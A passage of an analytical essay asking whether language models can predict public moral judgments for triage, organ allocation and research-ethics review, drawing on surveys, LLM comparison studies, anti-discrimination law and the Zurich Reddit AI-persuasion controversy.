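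Human polls make mistakes too. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with polling averages on the same day across 14 races. The typical error on the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for the polling averages. Verasight has a strong incentive to stress that the human polls were more accurate, but the difference was small. Elections are also among the easiest subjects to simulate, because pollsters and journalists publish so much about how each group votes.

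THESEUS shows how much this familiarity can help. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight tried newer models, combinations of models and live news, but none helped. A draft triage rule for one city's hospitals is very different from a standard polling question, and few of the people it would affect most have ever answered a survey about it.

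## Could a model inform triage and organ allocation?

A triage policy has to specify who gets scarce treatment first, on what grounds, and who applies the rule. It also has to specify whether doctors may take a ventilator from a patient who is doing badly and give it to one with better chances, and whether the rule binds doctors or only guides them. Organ allocation raises similar questions, but with more time to answer them. In the United States, for example, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps a national registry and sets the allocation rules in advance.

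The simplest output a model could give a hospital is a single ranking, either of patients or of principles such as "save the most lives". Surveys and discussions from the COVID-19 pandemic show that such a ranking would leave out a lot.

### What people wanted in the pandemic

*Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports three experiments with 1,868 US residents in April and May 2020. The researchers excluded 418 of them for failing simple comprehension checks. Each participant read about one hospital's policy, then rated whether the policy was good and whether they would choose that hospital for themselves or a loved one. The scores below are averages of the two ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They come from the second experiment, which compared rules for new patients with rules for taking resources from one patient for another.

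| Who has priority | New patients | Moving resources between patients |
|---|---|---|
| The most seriously ill | 4.70 | 4.05 |
| Those most likely to recover | 4.58 | 3.86 |
| Those who arrived first | 3.53 | 4.54 |
| Those who can contribute most to society | 2.69 | 2.32 |

In the last column, "first come, first served" means that doctors never take resources from a patient before the patient recovers or dies. People opposed this policy for new patients, but it was the only one they clearly supported for patients already in treatment. A model that used a single ranking of the four principles would be wrong about at least one of these situations.

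Support also depended on which group the policy disadvantaged. In the third experiment, a hospital gave priority to patients with the best chance of recovery, then found that this disadvantaged a particular group. It either kept the policy or gave the group equal priority, which meant that fewer people would recover. When the group was people of colour, keeping the policy scored 3.90 and changing it scored 4.91. For people with substance use disorders, keeping it scored slightly higher (4.74 against 4.39), though that difference could be due to chance. The paper also cites an earlier Maryland study in which 83% of participants in Howard County said that saving the most lives was always or often an acceptable rule, compared with 33% in East Baltimore, so a single prediction for the whole state would not describe either place.

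Many people in Germany and Italy did not favor either side when asked which patients a hospital should treat first. Demel, Grassi and colleagues asked 820 people the same question in March, May and July 2020 (*How German and Italian Laypeople Reason about Distributive Shortages during COVID-19*, 2022). In the question, a hospital has 1,000 patients and can treat 500 immediately. Participants answered on a slider from 0, for putting young and otherwise healthy patients first because they are more likely to survive, to 100, for putting older patients and those with existing conditions first because they are at higher risk of dying.

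The average was 55.84, and many people chose exactly 50. A model that had to choose one group would predict that the public prefers to treat older patients first, which is a poor summary of these answers. Demel and colleagues suggest that people who chose 50 may have felt unsure or uninformed, or found the question too hard. But the slider started at 50, so some may have left it there. Others may have wanted to treat both groups equally, which the scale did not offer as a separate option. The difference matters to a hospital, which could give more information to people who feel uninformed but would already have an answer from people who want equal treatment.

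Opinions also changed during the study. In March, Germans were more inclined than Italians to favour older patients, but by May the two countries were about the same. The researchers suspect that Italians answered differently at first because their hospitals were already overwhelmed. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 32, so the exact figures may not hold for either country. Still, a model trained on answers from a quiet period could mispredict how the same people would answer in an emergency.

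Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, gave people much longer to think, in four two-hour online workshops with 22 residents of south-east London in August and September 2020. Participants heard presentations, discussed cases in small groups and then made recommendations. They firmly rejected putting younger people first so that the young could also reach old age, or so that the young could finish projects such as raising children. They disliked lotteries. They preferred saving the most lives to saving the most years of life, because most felt that "a life is a life".

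The residents changed their minds on other points. They were suspicious of judging patients by quality of life, but gradually accepted it as a secondary consideration when patients' medical conditions were very similar. They initially thought "first come, first served" was the fairest rule, then worried it would favour people with better access to a hospital. They also came up with a principle the researchers had not presented, priority for the vulnerable, which covered both groups at higher risk and individuals in greatest need. Some objected that favouring particular groups was itself a form of discrimination, and others worried about using scarce resources on the patients least likely to survive.

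The participants ended up with three values to balance, equality, efficiency and vulnerability, each of which limited the others. For example, most wanted to favour patients with better chances of survival, but to treat people equally when the chances were close. They wanted the values to serve as guidance, with groups of doctors making the decisions. A ranking could not represent these limits or the role left to doctors, and a model that chose only among the researchers' four principles could not have suggested the one that participants added. The sample is far too small to represent London, but the discussion shows the kind of answer that a quick survey, or a model fitted to one, would miss. It does not show whether a model could predict the results of such a discussion.

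### Two tests of language models

Hosseini and colleagues compared the answers of 12 language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those ordinary people had given to the same questions in an earlier study. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 set-ups. Each model answered as a simulated participant, much as it would if a hospital used it as a proxy.

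In the stories, one of two kidney patients had a history of heavy drinking, smoking, drug use or, in some versions, a poor diet. The models and people agreed almost exactly that this patient was responsible for the behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. They disagreed about what should follow from it:

| Who should get the kidney? | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
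|---|---|---|---|
| The patient without the harmful behaviour | 67.6% | 9.4% | 24.7% |

Most of the other people, and nearly all of the models in most set-ups, chose to decide at random. The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). In their explanations, the models usually acknowledged that the patient was responsible, then set this aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment.

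A hospital that tested a proxy only on responsibility ratings would have found an excellent match and might then have trusted a badly wrong prediction in the kidney cases. Testing it on one disease might not be enough either. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer case, but gave priority to the non-smoker in 85% of hip replacement cases.

In earlier research on kidney choices, models made the opposite error and rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues think the difference comes from their scenarios, where the patients were otherwise identical and the behaviour made no medical difference. Newer models have come out since, but greater capability may not help, because extended reasoning moved the choices slightly further from people's.

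The models' answers may still be right about fairness. There is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets a kidney, and the researchers do not side with the public. But a hospital that wanted a forecast of public opinion would have received answers closer to an argument against that opinion.

A second test has nothing to do with public opinion. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, collected 87 patient descriptions from training materials for START and jumpSTART, two American systems for sorting casualties after a disaster. A model has to put each patient in one of four categories:

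- red: life-threatening injuries that need immediate treatment
- yellow: serious injuries that can wait for several hours
- green: minor injuries
- black: dead or unlikely to survive, with palliative care for those still alive

The researchers marked the answers against the official solutions. Five of the six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, consistently did better than guessing, while Mistral did not. The commercial models mostly erred by giving patients too many resources, and the open models by giving them too few.

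When the researchers told GPT-4 to follow utilitarianism, it did worse, even though the official rules have the broadly utilitarian aim of saving as many lives as possible. So telling a model the principle behind a rule is a poor substitute for giving it the rule itself. All six models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

Even a perfect score on this benchmark would show only that a model can apply a rule that professionals have already chosen, not that the public accepts the rule or that it saves more lives than another. Kirch and colleagues cite a review of 20 triage systems, which concluded that none was known to be superior. Researchers would have to follow patients to find out whether a model's choices lead to better outcomes, and neither test included this follow-up. Kirch and colleagues explicitly do not suggest using these models for real triage.

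### People do not always agree with themselves

A model of kidney allocation choices, such as the one Freedman and colleagues fitted to paired comparisons, assumes that people have fairly stable preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by showing people the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They reordered the patients and their features to make repeats harder to notice.

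In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. The group split almost evenly between the two. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time on three controversial pairs like this one, and less than 1% of the time on three easy pairs.

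Even a model that knew each person's usual choice would therefore be wrong about one time in seven or eight on the controversial pairs. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to be the main reason. They were also less consistent when the formula fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests they found these cases close.

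The instability also affected whole models. The researchers fitted a separate formula to each person's choices in each session. On average, two formulas for the same person gave the same result for 83% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 78% for formulas for two different people. Part of the disagreement between one person's formulas comes from having only about 60 choices per session. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, the formulas agreed on only 89% of pairs.

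Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) confirmed the pattern in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. The models' predictions also got worse over time for the least stable participants.

Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They might have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of answering questions. A model should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but researchers cannot tell them apart from the choices alone.

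Choices also don't always reveal how people reason. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States who were asked to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Half of them used thresholds or other rules in which a feature's weight was not proportional to its size. Some thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not how many. Others gave weight to waiting time only after about five years, or counted children only if the patient was young.

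A formula with fixed weights can misrepresent people's moral views. Suppose a woman thinks that having children should count for as much as four years on the waiting list, regardless of how many children a patient has. A formula that gives four years' credit per child matches her view of a patient with one child, but it gives a patient with three children 12 years' credit instead of four. Lowering the weight to fit large families makes the formula wrong about small ones.

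Builders can add thresholds and exceptions to a model, but Keswani and colleagues point out that these would have to differ from person to person. More flexible models can learn these without anyone writing them down, though such models are harder to interpret. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, models of this kind predicted about 89% of individual choices. That may be accurate enough for forecasting choices, but it isn't enough to explain to a patient why they were refused.

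Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds while explaining their views, six said they were unsure of some judgments, and several wanted more information about the patients. A model that records only the final choice treats their answers the same as those of people who were certain. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies when people cannot decide, whereas earlier research on kidney choices looked at strict preferences.

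Sinnott-Armstrong proposed the adviser for the surgeon at 3 a.m. and helped write all of these kidney studies, so the doubts about such models come partly from people who want them to work.

### What the law rules out

Anti-discrimination law limits triage rules even when a majority would support them. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court ruled that lawmakers had violated the constitution by failing to protect disabled people in case hospitals had to ration care, according to Reuters' *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* (2021). Parliament passed a national triage rule the following year, but the court struck it down in 2025. Germany's disability commissioners stress in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) that the court did so on formal grounds, because the federal parliament lacked the power to make the rule. Eberhardt explains in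 *Germany* (2025), written for the Law Library of Congress, that the states can make their own rules if they meet the requirements of the 2021 ruling.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services finalised a rule on disability discrimination. Disability Scoop's *Feds Bar Disability Discrimination In Health Care* (2024) reports that the rule covers organ transplants and care in a crisis, and that ideas about the value of a disabled person's life must not influence these decisions. According to the US Administration for Community Living, the rule also prohibits denying or limiting access to care with any tool, including a scoring method, that gives less value to extending a life because of disability.

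A model fitted to public choices could easily become such a tool. If people tended to favour non-disabled patients, the model would learn to give less weight to a disabled patient's extra years of life. A hospital that used the model's scores to ration care would probably break the rule, and the model's accuracy in predicting public choices would not be a defence.

A policy can discriminate by age directly, by putting everyone over 70 last, or indirectly, by using a criterion that never mentions age but mostly disadvantages older people. Kuylen and colleagues report that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) left life expectancy out of its COVID-19 guidance to avoid indirect discrimination but kept the chance of survival. Savulescu and others objected that the chance of survival also disadvantages older people, so the guidance already tolerated indirect discrimination.

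Kuylen and colleagues distinguish life expectancy from the chance of surviving a particular illness. Older people almost by definition have fewer years left, but how much age affects survival depends on the illness. They also cite an argument that using life expectancy discriminates against disabled people, while using the chance of survival does not. Triage practice has varied, and Italy applied an age threshold at the peak of the first wave of COVID-19.

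Deleting age and disability from a model does not solve the problem, because other features can stand in for them. The kidney studies described patients by the years of life they would gain, which depend heavily on age, and by the hours they could work after a transplant, which may depend on disability. Most interviewees did not want working hours to count, but a model could still give weight to those hours if they predicted people's choices. A language model has no list of features to delete. Lawyers would therefore have to check the resulting policy as well as the data that went into it.

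### Drafting a policy and deciding at the bedside

A model could help most while a policy is still a draft. Staff could test the wording on it before sending out a survey. They might discover that "first come, first served" doesn't make clear whether doctors may remove a ventilator from a patient who arrived early, and rewrite it. They could also use the model to find objections, such as the Londoners' point that some people can get to a hospital sooner than others, but they would still need to ask residents whether the list of objections was complete.

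Using a prediction as advice requires more evidence. At a minimum, the hospital should test the model against local people's answers to the actual allocation question, with details such as who would lose out and whether treatment has already begun. Staff should also see how many people were undecided, which an average would hide. Even if the prediction is accurate, the drafters have to compare it with ethical principles, as in Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, and with the law. There is little reason to let a model replace the survey or workshop, because language models have failed on the kind of question that a triage policy has to answer, and building a kidney allocation model requires people's choices in the first place.

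By the time a doctor is treating a patient, the policy should already have settled how much weight public opinion gets. If the doctor asks a model what the public would want for this patient, public opinion counts a second time, without the debate and legal checks that the policy went through. The facts also change quickly. Kirch and colleagues note that staff in a disaster have to reassess patients as their condition changes and new casualties arrive, often with incomplete information.

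Someone also has to answer for the decision. One interviewee liked the idea of following a computer's answer so as not to "feel regret or guilt about it". That might spare doctors some distress, but it could make them less willing to question a bad recommendation. Most interviewees who thought AI could help still wanted human oversight.

A model of the surgeon's own judgment avoids some of these problems, because it does not bring in public opinion and leaves the decision to her. It could be a good way to catch slips, by warning her when she is about to choose a patient she would almost never choose when rested. But she is more likely to want help when two patients seem to have equally strong claims, and in such cases her own choices may vary from day to day. If the model disagrees with her then, she can't tell whether she is making a mistake or the model has learned a preference she never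 firmly held.

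## Could a model screen research proposals for ethics committees?

An ethics committee could use a model to check whether a research proposal follows the rules and fits the committee's past decisions, or to forecast how participants or the public would react to the study. If the model flags a consent form for leaving out a required statement, staff can confirm the omission by reading the form, but they can confirm a forecast that participants will feel betrayed only by asking people.

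### Checking a proposal against rules and precedents

Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, blame many delays in ethics review on small budgets, overworked staff and applications that omit details or contradict themselves. These problems have little to do with moral disagreement. Committees also often lack a searchable record of their own decisions, so they may treat two similar studies differently without noticing. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that each committee adapt a language model to its own work, but they have not built such a system and call for pilot studies.

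Builders would first collect laws, research ethics literature and the institution's policies, along with the committee's past applications, minutes and decision letters. They would then fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on specialised text, first with material that suits any committee and then with one institution's documents.

The model would also have a retrieval system, which turns each document into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, finds the passages closest to a question, and gives them to the model before it answers. A committee could then account for a new law by adding it to the system's documents, and members could see which passages an answer drew on. Before using the model, staff and lawyers would compare its recommendations with past decisions. Once it was in use, regular audits would compare its recommendations with the committee's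 final decisions, and developers would use the differences to train it further.

Suppose a researcher applies to interview bereaved parents. In a pre-review, the model might flag that the information leaflet lacks the counsellor's phone number promised in the application. It might also suggest full committee review because the parents are vulnerable. It would then write a preliminary report with a summary, similar past cases and a tentative assessment of the risks and benefits.

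Later, the model would check the committee's draft decision for consistency with its earlier ones. For example, if the committee had made another team wait six months after a death before contacting the family, but was about to approve this study without a waiting period, the model would flag the difference. Members would still make the final decision, and could add a waiting period or explain why the cases differ.

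Staff can check in seconds whether a phone number is missing, but a model's tentative view of the risks is harder to check. That view is in effect a prediction of what the committee would conclude, so it could replace the members' own first impression. Spirit of Science Policy's *Chat-IRB?*, an interview with a co-author of the proposal, similarly separates "mundane" uses, such as summaries, from more substantive ones, such as prompting a committee to reconsider a decision.

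In November 2025, Seah said that committees were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews (Kusterbeck, 2025, *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*). But some committees were already offering it to applicants. The board at App State, a university in North Carolina, launched a tool in June 2025 that comments on draft applications. More than 80% of the applications the board receives each year need edits.

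### What the models found and missed

In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025) tested two general chatbots on a real proposal about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products on YouTube and TikTok. The proposal was to collect the videos automatically and study how the language in them had changed since 2020. Two trained ethicists each reviewed it, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times with almost the same instructions. The table shows how many reviews raised some of the issues.

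| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5) | Claude (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bias in the data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons for not asking for consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The platforms' rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether this counts as research on human subjects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
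| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The models reliably identified the standard problems, and their responses included data security, which neither ethicist mentioned. Some of the agreement may come from the instructions, which suggested common topics such as consent, privacy and vulnerable groups to both humans and models. None of the models' responses raised the question of whether the study counted as research on human subjects, which determines what oversight it needs.

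Running a model several times helps catch issues that it mentions only occasionally, but not issues that it never mentions. If each run has a 20% chance of raising the platforms' rules, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of five runs will raise them.

Both models listed 7.6 issues per review on average, and most often eight. Hey and colleagues suspect that this number reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than the proposal. They tested only one proposal, so they could not tell whether the models would also find eight issues in a harmless study. A list of issues also doesn't settle whether a study should go ahead. The university's board had approved the study in this proposal as exempt from full review, after staff made sure that the researchers had taken precautions.

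*Assessing the Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Platforms as Institutional Review Board Members* (2024) covers more of a committee's routine work. It gave three AI platforms ten case studies and judged their answers against good clinical practice, a set of standards for trials on people. The platforms spotted breaches of the standards, conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups, and suggested criteria for faster review. They also drafted operating procedures for committees, though with some differences. The study concluded that people still had to check the output for accuracy.

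Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe another early test, in which four models reviewed seven cases. Each model noticed several ethical issues, but the reviews also had important omissions. Current models may well miss less. But these tests compared models with written standards or expert analysis, and a model could do well on both without being able to predict how participants would feel.

### Asking people about a study before it starts

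Researchers have forecast reactions to a study by surveying people who are not in it. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Anticipating Experimental Risks Using Surveys*, call this an ethical-response survey. Their first such survey led them to abandon a study they had prepared and had approval to run. They had planned to email victims of password breaches to ask how security researchers should treat the leaked data. More respondents worried about these unsolicited emails than about researchers using every victim's leaked data without contacting anyone.

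In July 2014, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo surveyed 3,539 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about five real studies, which they presented as hypothetical. For each study, respondents read a description and said whether they would want someone they cared about to take part and whether the researchers should go ahead. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo counted a "no" to the first question as concern and a "no" to the second as disapproval.

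One of the five was Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from users' news feeds to see whether this changed the mood of their own posts. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* puts the number of users at about 700,000. They had not consented, and nobody outside the company provided meaningful ethical oversight. The experiment became controversial soon after its publication in June 2014.

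By the time of the survey, 41% of respondents had heard of the Facebook experiment. A second paper, *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern* (2014), therefore concentrates on the 2,102 who had not. Of these, 207 read the description closest to what Facebook did, and the rest read altered versions. All 2,102 read about the other four studies.

| Study | Concern | Disapproval |
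|---|---|---|
| Sending students fake emails to obtain their passwords | 45% | 29% |
| Redirecting spam recipients to an imitation shop | 46% | 25% |
| Hiding posts on Facebook | 35% | 24% |
| Imitating a computer's request for a password | 28% | 16% |
| Showing a deceptive security warning | 15% | 7% |

University ethics boards had approved all of these except Facebook's. Indiana University's board had expected the fake emails to cause participants "minimal to no real harm". Participants later left 440 comments on the study's blog, most of them negative, before the researchers closed it to comments. Survey respondents raised some of the same complaints, including that friends would think someone had hacked their accounts. But Schechter and Bravo-Lillo were already aware of the backlash, so they knew which answers to look for.

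They also checked one figure against real participants. In the survey, 7% disapproved of the security-warning study. Among people who had taken part in it, between 3% and 8% disapproved, depending on how one counts those who declined to answer or to share their answers. This is a good match, but it covers only one fairly uncontroversial study, whose participants came from the same website as the survey's respondents.

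Surveys like this may also underestimate opposition. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, point out that people with the most negative attitudes toward research are the least likely to be represented in it. A language model could in principle capture more of their views, because it learns from public comments by people who would never fill in a survey. But simulated panels have tended to leave out strong objectors, so a model may miss them too.

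Schechter and Bravo-Lillo also used the survey to look for a less objectionable design. When the description said that Facebook would only add positive posts and not hide any, disapproval fell from 24% to 14% and concern from 35% to 20%. Respondents' comments help explain this. One feared missing an uncle's updates about a sick grandmother, and another asked what would happen if a hidden post was a cry for help. Researchers could use a model to test dozens of designs cheaply, then show the best few to people.

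However, no published test appears to have compared a model's predictions of people's reactions to a study with participants' actual reactions or with ethics committees' decisions. The Facebook experiment would now be a poor choice for such a test. Among respondents who had already heard of it, 46% disapproved of it when given the same description, almost twice the share among those who had not. A language model's training data probably includes coverage of the controversy. In a fairer test, researchers would record a model's forecast for a new study before it began and ask participants afterwards whether the study should have gone ahead.

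### What a forecast could have added in Zurich

A more recent experiment shows how a forecast might have fitted into committee review. Researchers from the University of Zurich ran an AI experiment on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). They used language models to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments. Users did not know that an AI had written them. In some, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used a model to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

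A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project. In a Washington Post report (Ho, 2025), the university said that the project consisted of four studies, one involving chatbots in online forums. The committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging", according to a statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not legally binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. They later apologised, but said that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

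The committee had therefore already noticed the main problems, and a forecast of angry users would not have given it the power to enforce its advice. The forecast might also have been too mild. In a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. A model that read the original plan would have had no reason to predict how people would react to a fake rape survivor.

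A forecast might still have persuaded the committee to insist that the researchers contact the moderators first. But then the moderators could have answered for themselves, and they say they would have refused. However, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one moderator told Retraction Watch they are happy to help researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand.

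The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. That is a reason not to label each comment, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't ask the moderators in private. The committee has since said it will coordinate with online communities before similar experiments, much as US rules already require researchers to consult the community before some emergency studies.

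Checking the proposal against the rules might have been more useful than forecasting the reaction. A model with access to the forum's rules could have flagged the ban on undisclosed AI. It might also have flagged data protection as an issue, since Swissinfo reports an official's concern that profiling the users may have broken the law.

Any such check depends on an honest application, however. In the profiling prompt that 404 Media published, the researchers falsely told the model that users had "provided informed consent". If an application contained the same false statement, a screening model would probably accept it, and so might a human committee that didn't ask to see the consent forms.

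### Why a reaction does not settle whether a study is permissible

The university told the moderators that the risks of the Reddit experiment, such as trauma, were minimal. Even if that was true, the users had grounds for complaint. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist, told Horizons that study participants must be informed of even low risks. The moderators also objected on behalf of the forum itself, which exists so that people can talk to other people, and adding up the risks to each user would miss that objection.

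In other cases, a reaction may have little to do with how a study treats people. When Schechter and Bravo-Lillo replaced "Facebook" with "Twitter" in the description, disapproval was 16% instead of 24%. The difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, some people were reacting to the company. They may have had good reasons to distrust Facebook, but hiding a post about a sick grandmother does the same harm on either site.

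Offence can also be a harm in itself. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors said they had ethical approval but retracted it after many complaints. The lead author apologised for distressing the community they had studied. A committee that had asked a few members of that community about the plan might have prevented this.

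Harmful studies can also cause no outcry. Only 11 of the 3,539 survey respondents thought they had been part of a study like the one on spam, and people can't complain about an experiment they never hear of. People may also approve of a study because they don't understand it. A short description of a drug trial could sound reasonable to the public even if the dose was dangerous. A model that correctly predicted the public's approval would then falsely reassure the committee, which would still need a pharmacologist to read the protocol.

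It is also unclear how much predicted disapproval should stop a study. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, and a rare objection can be the most important one. Of the 207 people who read the unaltered Facebook description without having heard of the experiment, only eight (less than 4%) mentioned users who were mentally ill or emotionally vulnerable, but their concern could be a reason to redesign the experiment. A model's forecast would therefore be more useful as a list of objections for the committee to investigate than as an approval rating.

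### Copied mistakes, confidentiality and responsibility

A model that learns from a committee's past decisions may learn its mistakes. If the committee has rarely asked how a study affects an online community, the model will probably not flag those effects either. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend testing for bias, regular audits and feedback from a range of people. But they also recommend training the model on cases where the committee's final decision differed from the model's recommendation. That improves the model only when the committee was right. If members wrongly overrule a good objection, the training will teach the model to stop flagging the problem. Audits would also need outside evidence, such as complaints from participants.

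Existing committees are not a very reliable standard. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite research showing that committees interpret the same regulations differently, and that they send some studies to the full board while exempting very similar ones. A model doesn't have to be perfect to improve on this, but the same inconsistency makes the model hard to test. If a model disagrees with a committee on one proposal in five, and a second committee would disagree with the first just as often, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the model or the first committee is wrong.

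Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope that a model could make a single committee more consistent over time. They don't expect models to make all committees agree, especially about social research, where risks such as a damaged reputation are hard to measure. Consistency is worth having if the precedents are sound. But after the Reddit experiment, the Zurich committee decided to review such studies more strictly, and a consistency checker trained on its earlier decisions might have flagged the stricter approach as a deviation.

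Confidentiality is easier to deal with. Applications can contain unpublished ideas and sensitive details, which a committee should not paste into a public chatbot. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest running a smaller open model on the institution's own computers. People may still use public chatbots because they are more convenient. Hey and colleagues uploaded the beauty-products proposal to the free versions of two commercial chatbots, even though they did not publish its text for reasons of intellectual property.

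Over-reliance is a more serious problem, because members who receive a polished report may read the application less carefully. Seah told Kusterbeck that doctors usually have the training to question an AI's medical advice, but many committee members have no formal training in ethics. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend training and reminders that the model can be wrong, though whether these work depends on how strongly AI advice influences people.

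Hey and colleagues would rather researchers use the models while designing a study. They consider the risk to researchers' own skills low, since researchers do so little ethical reflection now, but they admit nobody has tested this. An advantage of their approach is that the committee can still review the finished proposal without seeing the model's output.

The pressure to save time may be greatest at commercial boards, which review studies for a fee. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports critics' concern that these boards might put efficiency first. Seah expects commercial boards to be among the first to adopt these systems because they have the means to build them quickly.

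If a model misses something, it may be unclear who is responsible. The Chat-IRB proposal formally leaves the final decision to people, but in practice responsibility can be unclear even when only people are involved. Thomas Harter, who chairs a hospital system's review board, told Kusterbeck that researchers count on the board to catch errors, while the board counts on the researchers to ensure the study is sound. Both could also come to rely on a model. In the Reddit case, the researchers told the moderators that the university's board had approved the study, and the university said that the researchers were responsible for carrying it out.

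## Can a model predict what people would judge if they were informed and impartial?

A model that predicts raw judgments also reproduces people's mistakes, such as the belief that nobody over seventy survives on a ventilator. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want to correct the predictions after the seven steps of Artificial Improved Democracy, so that the model predicts idealised judgments.

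Their argument has five steps:

1. People already accept that ignorance, confusion and bias distort moral judgments, since they criticise one another's judgments on these grounds.
2. Researchers can measure how much each of these shifts judgments by varying what people know, how complicated a case is and which traits of the patients they can see.
3. A model that has learned these effects can predict what people would say without them.
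4. Someone who is informed, rational and impartial is an ideal observer, whose disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong.
5. The corrected prediction is therefore evidence about what is right, and people who have to decide should take it into account.

The first step addresses the objection that experts would be correcting the public by standards the public doesn't share. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help people apply their own standards. They compare this to how linguists distinguish what speakers know about their language from how they actually use it.

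The fourth step comes from ideal observer theory, which they trace to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Roderick Firth. On this theory, roughly, we are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it and of other acts of the same kind. An observer who condemned killing bald people but not people with hair would be arbitrary, and so not ideal. The theory doesn't specify whether ideal observers judge by consequences or by rules, so it is compatible with both utilitarianism and Kantianism. But a utilitarian and a Kantian could both be informed, rational and impartial and still disagree about a triage rule. The hospital would then get two corrected predictions, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

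### How the corrections would work

To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers would vary how much information participants get about a case across four levels, from none to a lot. Suppose 60% of residents who haven't seen the survival rates would put patients over seventy last, compared with 35% of those who have. The model would then lower its prediction for uninformed residents by 25 points. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would call the informed judgment better only if the new information is relevant and participants see it as relevant.

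To measure confusion, researchers would show participants pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a participant gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the complexity may have overwhelmed them, and the model would instead predict their judgment of a simpler case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a sensible response to context, since a patient's waiting time may really matter more in light of the other facts.

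To reduce bias, researchers would hide traits that participants say should not count, such as race, religion and wealth. Other features, such as a postcode, can stand in for these traits, so researchers would also compare how often the model gives the kidney to black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and correct for any gap. This requires data on race, even though race should not affect the model's predictions. Researchers could correct for the effects of a question's wording and order in a similar way, by predicting what people would say if they had seen every version of the question.

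Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these suggestions rough and have not tested them all, but they see no obstacle in principle to collecting the data.

### The Marshall hypothesis

Their main evidence that such corrections are possible concerns the death penalty. In *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 case, US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment, and that fully informed people would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". The second claim is the best-known part of what researchers call the Marshall hypothesis. But Marshall expected evidence to have little effect on retributivists, who support the death penalty because they think murderers deserve it.

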